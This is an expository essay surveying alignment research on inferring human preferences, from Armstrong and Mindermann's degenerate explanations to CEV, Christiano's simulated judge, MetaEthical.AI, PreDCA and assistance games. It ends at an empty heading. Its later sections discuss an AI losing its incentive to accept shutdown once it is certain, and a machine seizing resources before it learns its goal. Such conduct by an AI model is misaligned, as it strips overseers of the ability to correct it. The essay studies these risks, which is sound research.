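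In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could infer a person's rewards and irrationality together. They represent a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's errors and biases. To favour the observer, they assume it knows the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

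Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π for every R. Ana's behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, whether it has her loving cake, hating it or being indifferent to it.

Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. The table compares them with the explanation most people would give, using the example of Ana, who eats cake every evening.

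| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What a machine serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted dieter | Losing weight matters more than cake | Gives in when there is cake in the house | Help her keep cake out of the house |
| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
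| Greedy planner and its reward, both reversed | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop her doing whatever she would have done |

All four explanations predict that she will eat cake tonight. A machine that adopted the reversed explanation would take the cake away, which a dieter might want, but it would also stop her from phoning her brother.

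Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly a machine could do. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the best score available under the person's true reward function and the score the policy gets. They apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that if every reward function remains possible, then for any policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

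The proof compares any reward function R with its negative, −R. A policy's regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst achievable scores under R, because whatever the policy gains on one it loses on the other. At least one of the regrets is therefore at least half the gap. Choosing the R with the largest gap gives the bound.

If rewards run from −1 to 1, for example, giving Ana cake when she wants fruit could give her 2 points less than fruit would. A machine that tosses a coin each evening has an average regret of 1 whichever she wants, and no other rule has a better worst case. The bound applies only while every reward function is still possible, so an assumption that rules some out may lower it.

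### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face countless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Running a compatible planner on its reward function generates the policy. This takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is also hardly more complex than the policy, since a short program can build the pair from it. For example, the program can compute the greedy planner's reward just by checking whether an action is the one Ana would take. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of her behaviour.

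Simplicity also cannot distinguish an explanation from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. If (p, R) fits Ana's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. If one explanation is that Ana is a tempted dieter, its opposite is that she wants to gain weight but is so bad at pursuing this that she acts exactly like a tempted dieter. The two explanations are about equally short.

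The bound on regret and the theorem that any reward function fits any policy are fully proved, but the results about simplicity depend on the programming language. A perverse language could represent the tempted dieter by the single symbol "0" and make every other explanation extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results for languages they call reasonable, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a planner, have short programs, but how short these programs must be is a matter of intuition.

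They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of Ana's biases would have to specify, for example, how far an arbitrary number changes what she would pay for chocolate, and why it changes what she would pay for wine by a different amount. It would also contain judgements that her behaviour does not settle. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a 1974 study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. These are reasonable grounds for the conjecture, but showing that the accepted explanation is complicated does not prove that a simpler one generates the same behaviour.

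How strongly Occam's razor favours an explanation also depends on how much longer its rivals are. In the usual mathematical version of the razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If reversing the planner and the reward adds ten bits, the original is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as the reversed version. But the razor can still favour the wrong explanation, because the true one is not always shorter. A program that minimises penalties need be no longer than one that maximises rewards.

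The same argument could be made about physics, since an empty universe plus a law listing everything that ever happens would also fit all the data. Physicists still manage to separate the laws of nature from the conditions the universe started from, but they can test a theory by its predictions. Such tests don't help with Ana, because all the explanations of her behaviour make the same predictions while differing about what would be good for her.

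Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring a simple reward function favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, and requiring a simple planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an explanation that was indifferent in half of Ana's situations and greedy in the rest could still meet that requirement.

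People nevertheless judge one another's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For example, almost everyone regards paying more for a keyboard because of a social security number as a mistake, and paying more for better chocolate as a preference.

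### The same problem in economics

Economists who advise governments need to know what is good for people, and for a long time they inferred this from what people choose. Experiments on framing and anchoring made that inference difficult.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to keep using choices to assess welfare. They describe each choice by the options available and by *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation, such as the order of the options, that may affect the choice but that an adviser considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. Option x ranks above y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

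Suppose a cafeteria offers cake, fruit and stale bread. Ana takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter, and never takes the bread. P\* then ranks cake and fruit above bread, but leaves them unranked against each other. P\* cannot contain cycles. If cake ranked above fruit, fruit above bread and bread above cake, Ana could not choose anything from a counter with all three, because each would rank below one of the others.

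Bernheim and Rangel also prove that if someone's choices are only slightly inconsistent, the method gives nearly the same results as ordinary welfare economics. But because P\* always follows consistent choices, it ranks cake above fruit for anyone who always chooses cake, including a dieter who regrets it every time. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an adviser to discard choices made when the person misunderstood the options. For instance, Americans in Britain often look the wrong way before stepping into the road, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car.

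In other cases it is much less clear which choice to discard. Suppose Ana chooses fruit for next Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes she chooses cake. Some economists would trust the earlier choice because she made it calmly, and others the later one because she could appreciate the cake properly only when it was in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel say that her pattern of choices cannot settle this. Asking her which choice should count does not help much, since her answer is another choice made at a particular moment. We would then have to ask which of her choices about choices should count, and so on indefinitely.

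### Is there a rational person inside?

Many behavioural economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel and try to reconstruct the consistent preferences a person would have acted on if they had made no errors of reasoning. Critics call this *preference purification*. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology.

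One of their examples is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, whereas students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to test whether removing errors would reveal a true preference. Joe chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, so he knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is. If those facts don't determine which is better overall, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and makes no error in taking it. He could adopt a fixed ranking because he thinks rational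 people must have one, but he would have to make it up, and there is no reason to call it Joe's preference.

The criticism is strongest where someone has to weigh very different goods, such as pleasure against health. It is weaker where an independent standard exists for judging the choice. Infante and colleagues accept, for example, that a household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity has probably made a mistake.

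Defenders of purification reply that they do not need to believe in an inner agent, since purified preferences can be a useful construction for measuring welfare. That answers the complaint about psychology, but they still need a reason to construct one ranking for Joe rather than another. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and classifies theories by whether they let consumers' choices determine what is good for them or require it to be the same in every context. When choices vary with the context, as Joe's do, it is hard to satisfy both demands. Bernheim and Rangel can leave cake and fruit unranked, but a theorist who wants a complete utility function has to rank them.

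### Adding normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards would let a machine infer the rest from data. Researchers have already inferred people's rewards while modelling particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) builds models that follow the steps people seem to take when deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each model first simplifies each fact about the patients. Some people, for example, care whether a patient has dependants but ignore how many. The model then combines the results, perhaps just by counting how many facts favour each patient. These models predicted people's decisions at least as accurately as earlier models and were easier to understand.

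A good description of somebody's reasoning doesn't settle which parts of it a machine should follow. A person who ignores the number of dependants may be saving effort, or may believe on principle that a parent of four has no stronger claim than a parent of one. A machine deciding for them should correct the shortcut but respect the principle, yet the model of their reasoning is the same in both cases.

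Armstrong later set out a research agenda built on an explicit normative assumption. People often imagine two situations that differ in one respect and judge one better, as when somebody thinks "I wish I were rich". Armstrong calls these judgements *partial preferences* and proposes to define a person's preferences by them. He accepts that adopting this definition is a decision that the facts do not require.

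Under the agenda, a machine would estimate how Ana would respond to brief questions that do not push her into unusual states of mind, because few of her partial preferences are in her mind at any moment. It would then group similar responses, extend them to cases she had not considered, give each a weight and add them up. It would also include her *meta-preferences*, her preferences about her own preferences, and let them change the weights.

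Suppose Ana's liking for a slice of cake has a weight of 3 and her wish not to set back her diet has a weight of 2, so cake comes out ahead by 1. If she also wishes that cravings had less influence on her, and the machine responds by halving the craving's weight to 1.5, fruit comes out ahead by 0.5. The outcome therefore depends on weights that her behaviour did not determine. Armstrong hoped that many choices of method would produce acceptable results, because strong and general preferences, such as the wish that nobody kill everyone, would rule out the disastrous ones. He estimated at least a 10% chance of reaching safe AI this way.

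Wei Dai doubted that existing machine learning could extend partial preferences in this way. Many people value pleasant experiences, for example, but nobody knows how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system is having one. Armstrong agreed that current methods could not do it, though he saw this as a problem of connecting concepts to the world. Another commenter pointed out that once someone has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong agreed and said this was why he spoke of constructing a utility function rather than learning one.

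On this view, preference resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of belief. Dennett held that people treat one another as having beliefs and desires because this helps them predict what others will do, and he called this the intentional stance. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* describes a similar attitude, but its purpose is to find out what someone prefers in order to satisfy that preference.

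### Looking inside the head

Armstrong's agenda also relies on facts about what happens inside the brain. Nesov had also come to think that behaviour alone might not be enough to infer preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where looking inside would help.

Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. Her call is consistent with two opposite aims. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

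Now suppose Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants the money. (With a human Alice, an observer could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but would be using ordinary assumptions about human motives to interpret it.)

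Someone reading a program's code has to trust that a variable named "probability of winning" stands for that, and brains don't have even these labels. Armstrong suggested working out what a brain state represents by testing how well it predicts things in the outside world. For example, a state that reliably occurs when a person is rich might represent wealth. He warned that researchers who try enough complicated combinations of brain activity will find a match for almost anything.

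Neuroscientists have found brain activity that tracks how much people value things, but it can vary with context, as choices do. In 2008 Hilke Plassmann and colleagues gave people the same wine twice with different prices attached. People said they enjoyed it more when they thought it was expensive, and activity rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that responds to pleasant experiences. The scans did not show which of the two responses better reflected how much people liked the wine. Perhaps they did enjoy it more at the higher price, in which case there was no error to correct.

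Evidence from the brain is more useful when people already agree on what would count as a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for learning which cues predict rewards, so an addict who sees a familiar cue bases their choice on a false forecast. This supports discarding choices made near such cues, if one accepts that choices based on false forecasts should not count.

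Artificial neural networks give some idea of how hard it would be to explain the brain fully. Researchers can read every connection in a network, record all its activity and repeat an experiment exactly. Even so, they have struggled to explain completely how a large network produces its behaviour, and brains are much harder to record.

Even with a complete account of the brain, someone would still have to judge which parts count as preferences. If scientists found one circuit that produces Ana's craving for cake and another that maintains her diet, they could predict whether she would eat cake on a given evening. They could not discover from this whether a machine ought to help her get the cake or keep to her diet.

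### The circle

A machine that respects Ana's preferences should also respect her opinions about which of her choices are lapses. But letting her decide leads back to the circle that Dai, andreas and Nesov discussed. Her preferences determine which extraction method is right for her, yet nobody knows them precisely until they have used one.

Two methods of inferring Ana's preferences can each support their own use. The first treats what she says on calm reflection as her preference and the cake she eats in the evening as a lapse. On calm reflection, she says she wants a machine to treat her this way. The second relies on what she does and treats her resolutions as things she says to feel better. She has never thrown the cake away or asked anyone to lock it up, so by this method, she does not want a machine to interfere.

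A method fails this test if the preferences it extracts from Ana rank some other method higher, because its own results then imply that it is the wrong one. But passing the test proves little. The indifferent explanation gives her zero reward for everything, so it never ranks another method higher. Under the greedy explanation, when Ana protests that she is on a diet, her reward comes from the act of protesting, regardless of what she says.

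Nesov answered that no universal method interprets every agent as that agent would wish, so designers have to make a good enough guess. He wanted them to supply as little as possible by hand and take the rest from human beings, for instance from emulations of their brains. He also hoped someone would find a way to verify the result. Some theorists try to avoid extracting preferences altogether by defining a person's preferences as whatever that person would endorse after ideal reflection.

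Armstrong's agenda avoids the circularity by starting with a fixed method and revising it, within limits, according to Ana's meta-preferences. People do something similar when they use their present judgement to correct that same judgement, and they often improve it. The risk is that the starting method determines the result. Two research teams that began with different methods could produce different utility functions for Ana, and each could show that its function favoured the method it had used.

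## Can a machine be directed to preferences that nobody has written down?

If two research teams derived different utility functions for Ana, they could ask which one she would choose after thinking about it for as long as she liked. She doesn't have time to do that, but a designer could still tell a machine to do whatever she would choose after that much thought, and leave the machine to estimate her choice. Alignment theorists call this approach indirect normativity. According to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, it means specifying an AI's values by reference, for instance to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of stating them directly. The approach usually relies on *idealisation*, which replaces what a person wants now with what they would want if they were better informed or had thought for longer.

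### Defining something without computing it

Mathematicians often define numbers they cannot calculate. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay on giving values to machines, gives the example of the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. This description picks out exactly one number. A short program would eventually print it, but no computer will ever run for long enough.

We can still know a good deal about that number. The prime number theorem implies that about one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the numbers in that range is prime, so you could safely bet that primes make up no more than a millionth of them.

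A machine could treat a person's preferences in the same way. Suppose its goal is to follow the utility function that a program would print after simulating Ana thinking for a thousand years. The machine only has to reason about what the program would probably print, without running it, and could be confident that the utility function would not favour torturing her brother.

However, to turn "what Ana would choose after thinking" into a program, somebody has to specify how long she thinks, what she learns and whom she talks to.

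### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), leaves most of those details open. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

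To work out a person's volition, a machine needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. Its inputs are a readout of the person's brain or an approximate model of their mind, and whatever else the machine knows. The procedure estimates what the person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wished to be, and had grown up further alongside other people.

The wish to be a better person matters when someone's desires conflict. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he actually hates Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and the machine predicts that this wish will grow stronger over the years. When the machine models a version of Fred with less hatred, that version is horrified by the decision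 to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self.

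The machine would extrapolate everybody's volition and act where the results agree strongly enough, which is what "coherent" refers to. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this differs from a majority vote. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle are too great, the machine should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

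The proposal is a sketch. Yudkowsky calls the three measures ad hoc and describes the central step as "something complicated". Before a machine could use the proposal, somebody would have to define that step, find a way to measure spread, muddle and distance, and decide how much of each is too much. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) thought coherent extrapolated volition might be very difficult to implement and looked for easier alternatives to fall back on.

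### Christiano's simulated judge

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replaced the vague procedure with an exact one. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, did not consider it an adequate solution, but believed it was the first precise goal for an AI that would not obviously lead to terrible results. It works as follows:

1. Researchers record a person's brain in great detail. A mathematical rule then searches all possible models for one that explains the recordings.
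2. The definition connects this simulated person to an imaginary computer with unlimited time and memory. Such a computer is easy to define, for example as a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of memory.
3. The simulated person uses the computer for as long as they like. They might build themselves a pleasant place to live, create colleagues and simulate more capable minds to help them.
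4. The process eventually prints a number, U. The real machine's only goal is to make U as high as possible.

The result of a fixed calculation can depend on what the machine does, just as the value of U depends on how the agent chooses in Nesov's ambient control. The simulated people can work out what the real machine does, perhaps by simulating it, before they decide which number to print. If they would print 0.9 for a machine that helps people and 0.1 for one that doesn't, a machine that infers this will help people. They could even reward it for replacing itself with a better design.

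Christiano summarised the idea on LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation*, warning that nobody should run an AI with this goal. He valued its precision because it let people state their objections concretely, and the commenters did.

One of them imagined replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from a file but practically impossible to turn back into the file. A search with unlimited computing power would still find the right recordings, so U would be the same number, but a real machine could learn nothing about the person from the definition. A precisely defined goal can therefore give a machine no guidance if working out what it implies takes more computing power than the machine has.

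Christiano replied that the machine could use the understanding people already have of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted this, because nobody knew how to define a word like "torture" for a machine. Christiano's reply looks stronger now than in 2012, since language models can answer ordinary questions about what people would object to. But they learned this from human writing, and a machine would still need a reason to treat what people say as evidence about U.

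Another worry is that the machine might take over the resources people live on before it had worked out much about U, since more computing power would help it with almost any goal. Commenters coined the term "eventually-friendly AI" for a machine that might do great damage before discovering that it should not have.

The simulated person, alone with an unlimited computer, could also go mad, put off the task forever, or give themselves endless pleasure. Christiano expected them to start by making themselves comfortable and finding company, but admitted that their values might change. For example, once they realised they existed only in a hypothetical calculation, they might start to care more about hypothetical people. A selfish person might then tell the machine to serve the simulated people and not the real ones.

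*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that someone has to choose whose brain to record, at what age, and which parts of the body to simulate with it. Hunger makes people less generous and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out. But the capacity to suffer from hunger may be part of why people care about others who are hungry. These seemingly technical decisions could change what the person finally values.

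Christiano later suggested having the simulated person judge the machine's actions rather than possible worlds. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from his blog, defines the value of an action as how good he would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. The designers then don't have to decide in advance what worlds consist of or how to calculate an action's effects, because those questions are left to the reflection. This postpones the ontology problem without solving it. The reflecting person has to foresee consequences only as well as the machine can, since a benefit the machine cannot anticipate would not affect its choice.

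Given a suitable set of brain recordings, Christiano's definition would determine U exactly. But nobody has recordings good enough to produce a faithful simulation, or a way to check that a machine's conclusions about U are correct. Nor has anyone proved that the simulated person would reach a good verdict.

### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku, a philosopher by training, thinks it is a mistake to simulate the whole person. In answers to questions on LessWrong about *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku argued that simulated people would keep all their biases and might stagnate or slowly go insane. Ku thinks it would be cleaner to identify the part of a person's thinking that decides what to value, and extrapolate only that.

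Ku's design, MetaEthical.AI, assumes unlimited computing power and takes as input a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku's 2019 introduction) and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describe how the design derives a utility function from that model.

The program first searches for the *decision algorithm* that a brain carries out, meaning a set of beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing. Suppose one state of Ana's brain corresponds to believing that it will rain and preferring to stay dry, and under the algorithm someone with that belief and preference will take the bus. If the program runs its model of her brain forward from that state, the model should reach a state that corresponds to deciding to take the bus. Many algorithms might pass this test, so the program favours those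 that describe the brain compactly, explain as much of it as possible, and make Ana's beliefs consistent and her choices rational.

People also have standards for deciding what to value, and the program uses these to work out what Ana would value if she followed her own standards better. It simulates every way her mind could develop and combines the resulting utility functions. A version of Ana counts for more if it is more likely, meets her standards better, or has changed less for unrelated reasons, such as noise or bias. The program then translates the combined utility function from her concepts into events in the world and combines it with everyone else's.

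Ku wrote all this as code in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. In 2019, automated tests covered about 42% of the code's procedures, mostly the simpler ones, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. The only part Ku knew to be impossible to compute was Kolmogorov complexity, which could be replaced with an approximation. Ku thought the rest was computable, but it could take a "super-duper exponentially exponential" amount of time.

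Writing the theory as code made some gaps easy to find. One reader noticed that the theory ranked outcomes but not gambles, so it could not rank a middling outcome against an even chance of the best or the worst. The rankings of Ana's trips to work had the same gap until she compared a bus ride with a risky walk. Ku agreed that the rankings would have to cover gambles. The code also assumes a correct description of what the world contains.

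Other objections are philosophical. One reader remarked that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku answered that a change in somebody's values is a distortion if it does not come from following their own standards for deciding. This rule is clear, but it is a normative assumption, as is favouring interpretations that make people look rational.

Another reader compared desires to a thermostat, whose switch works the same way whether it controls a heater or an air conditioner. Nobody can tell which it controls without seeing what it is connected to. Similarly, a brain model might not show what a desire is about. Ku replied that people can refer to outside things by reasoning about causes, as when Ana thinks of her brother as whoever is causing the voice she hears on the telephone. This is plausible for her brother, but it is harder to see how it would work for something like fairness.

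### PreDCA

Christiano and Ku both assume somebody has shown the machine which brain to study. In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", in which the machine itself works out whom to assist, using its own program, its observations and a very broad set of hypotheses about the universe.

The machine first looks for its *precursors*, the agents who could have prevented it from running by behaving differently. Its programmers are precursors, but an animal that could have chewed through a cable might be one too, so the machine has to classify the precursors and pick out the people it should help. It then estimates what those people want and acts on that estimate.

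For the last step, Kosoy scores each utility function by how simple it is and how skilfully the person seems to pursue it. In a simplified form, the score is

2⁻ᴷ / q,

where K is the utility function's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well by that function as the person does.

Suppose "Ana wants a dry, pleasant journey" takes 20 bits to write down, and only one random policy in 2³⁰ would serve that aim as well as her own behaviour does. This explanation scores 2⁻²⁰ × 2³⁰ = 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The explanation that she is indifferent to everything might take only 2 bits, but every policy does equally well by it, so it scores 0.25. The explanation that she wants a wet, miserable journey scores far lower, because nearly any random policy would serve that aim better than hers does. The greedy explanation, that she values doing whatever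 she does, needs a long program to list all her behaviour. If random policies come from random programs, that length roughly cancels out the rarity of policies that match hers, and the score is about 1.

So the formula excludes the degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found, but only by adding the assumption that people are unusually good at getting what they want. That assumption works for Ana's commute but works badly for her diet. A random policy would often keep to the diet better than she does, and under the formula that would be evidence that she doesn't care about it.

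Parts of PreDCA have exact definitions in Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents uncertain about which universe they are in, but the protocol as a whole is still a sketch. It lacks a complete rule for deciding which precursors are the users, and nobody has an algorithm that could carry out the search on a real computer.

### Carlsmith's objections to idealisation

All these designs except PreDCA depend on what a person would value after some improvement. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether the question of what that person would value has an answer. He had been inclined to think that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it.

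Idealising someone's preferences works well when they rest on a plain mistake. If Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings, he would stop worrying about its happiness once he found out. A machine would also be easy to idealise if its programmers had stored its goal in one particular place, because they could give it more information without changing the goal. But people's values are mixed up with their habits, beliefs and moods, so the process of idealisation has to decide what their values are.

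Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, who might need a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world consists of complicated patterns of light moving between tiny mirrors. It says that the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became this being, but he can't tell from that whether to trust the change.

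Ordinary cases raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or errors of logic, yet turns its altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist who expects to be converted could see the change as either discovery or brainwashing. Deciding whether idealisation includes reading the novel requires a rule for telling the two apart, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each possible source of that rule.

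If the rule refers only to facts about the world, it will probably leave the result indeterminate. Someone with full information still has to decide how to weigh a simple theory against a strong intuition, and no fact settles this. The order in which people learn things may also matter. Ana might reach one set of values if she read the Stoics first and another if she first spent a year caring for a sick friend, even if she eventually did both.

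The rule could instead come from Ana's present opinions about how to improve herself, but those opinions can conflict or be wrong. Relying on them also gives special authority to her preferences about her own preferences, as Ku's program does. If Ana craves cake and wishes she didn't, both are desires, and it isn't obvious why the wish should always take priority.

The remaining possibility is to use the opinions of an idealised Ana, but this is circular, because someone has to idealise her before finding out how she would like to be idealised. As with extraction methods, self-approval is too easy a test, because anyone who could brainwash Ana into wanting only paperclips could also brainwash her into thinking that the process had improved her judgement.

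Adding more checks does not solve the problem. If ten copies of Ana spend a thousand years examining every step of her reasoning, we can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or who checks the copies' work. Christiano's unlimited computer allows as many checks as the simulated person wants, but that person still has to decide when to stop.

Carlsmith has another objection, about *passivity*. Suppose Ana should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, this rule can't help her decide, because the right answer is whatever she would choose. She still has to choose, and Carlsmith thinks that such choices partly create a person's values. Even if every form of idealisation produced the same version of Ana, she could still reject that version.

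This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to calculate Ana's formal preference before she has made up her mind, but less serious for a standard that leaves some decisions to her. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to keep options open where the future depends on choices people have not yet made, and Nesov described formal preference as an answer a person gives.

Indeterminacy may also be tolerable. Carlsmith notes that his possible idealised selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks. A machine could avoid whatever nearly all of Ana's possible selves reject, even if they never agreed on the best life for her. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, but it does not give the machine a complete ranking.

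### Small steps

In a comment on Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, Christiano agreed that idealisation does not work as a definition of what is good, but thought it a useful guide for people who are too busy avoiding disasters to work out their values. They can imagine a version of themselves without those pressures, whom they trust more than themselves, and let that version choose the next improvement. If people move in "little baby steps", with each version approving the next, they don't have to accept a process just because it approves of itself.

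For Ana, the first step might be a month of rest with no deadlines. She would probably trust the rested Ana to decide what to read next, and trust that Ana to decide whom to consult. Carlsmith accepted this as a reasonable way to decide whom to defer to. He would trust an imaginary version of himself who could travel anywhere and had unlimited time, but was not much cleverer than he is. He would be less confident that such advisers still spoke for him as they became stranger.

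Christiano did not claim that the steps could continue indefinitely. After dealing with the most obvious problems, people would again face hard questions about which improvements were best. Even simple steps can favour one side of a person over another. A month of rest might strengthen Ana's wish for a quiet life and weaken her ambition.

Approving of each step also does not guarantee approving of the end result. Quinn's self-torturer turns up a pain-inducing device by one setting a week, approves of every increase, and ends up in agony. A series of Anas could likewise approve of one another and end with someone the first Ana would have hated. One safeguard is to have the first Ana review the later ones too, and stop the process when she can no longer follow their explanations. This is much safer, but it prevents the process from reaching conclusions she could not understand.

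### Learning the reward while acting

In the other main approach, the machine learns a person's preferences while it acts instead of calculating them beforehand. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues described what researchers now call an *assistance game*. Its two players, a person and a machine, receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and revises these probabilities as it observes what the person does. The person has a reason to act in ways that reveal the reward function, because the machine will help them more if it learns what they want.

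Suppose a machine is renting a flat for Ana and has to choose between one near her brother and one near her office. It assigns a 60% probability to her preferring the flat near her brother. The right flat is worth 10 to her and the wrong one −10. Being asked is worth −1 to her, because she is busy.

| What the machine does | If she prefers the flat near her brother (0.6) | If she prefers the flat near her office (0.4) | Expected value |
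|---|---|---|---|
| Rents the flat near her brother | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Rents the flat near her office | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| Asks, then rents the one she names | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The machine should ask. Asking would stop being worthwhile if the machine were more than 95% sure, because the expected loss from a mistake would then be less than 5% of 20, or 1, which is the loss from asking.

This assumes that Ana's answer is always right. If she names the better flat only 90% of the time, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7, still much better than guessing. If she is right only 65% of the time, asking is worth 2, the same as renting the flat near her brother without asking. If her answer depends mostly on how the machine words the question, the machine should look for better evidence.

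Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues used similar reasoning in 2017 to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose the machine is about to rent the flat near Ana's brother, and she can stop it. Stopping it leaves her where she is, which is worth 0. Going ahead regardless is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. Letting her stop it when the choice is wrong is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. An uncertain machine therefore gains by letting Ana switch it off, as long as she is likely to do so only when its choice is wrong.

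The incentive disappears once the machine is certain. This is harmless if the machine is right, but it can become certain of something false if it never considered the true reward function. If Ana doesn't want to move at all, a machine that considers only the two flats will still interpret everything she does, including her complaints, as evidence for one flat or the other.

So the designers of an assistance game still have to say what counts as a person's true preference. They have to supply the set of possible reward functions and a model of how Ana's words and actions depend on them, including her mistakes. They can probably do this well enough for renting a flat, but for her whole life they would face the questions that Christiano and Ku tried to answer. The two approaches could work together, because a machine that aims at Christiano's U also has to act while U is still uncertain.

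### Work since 2025

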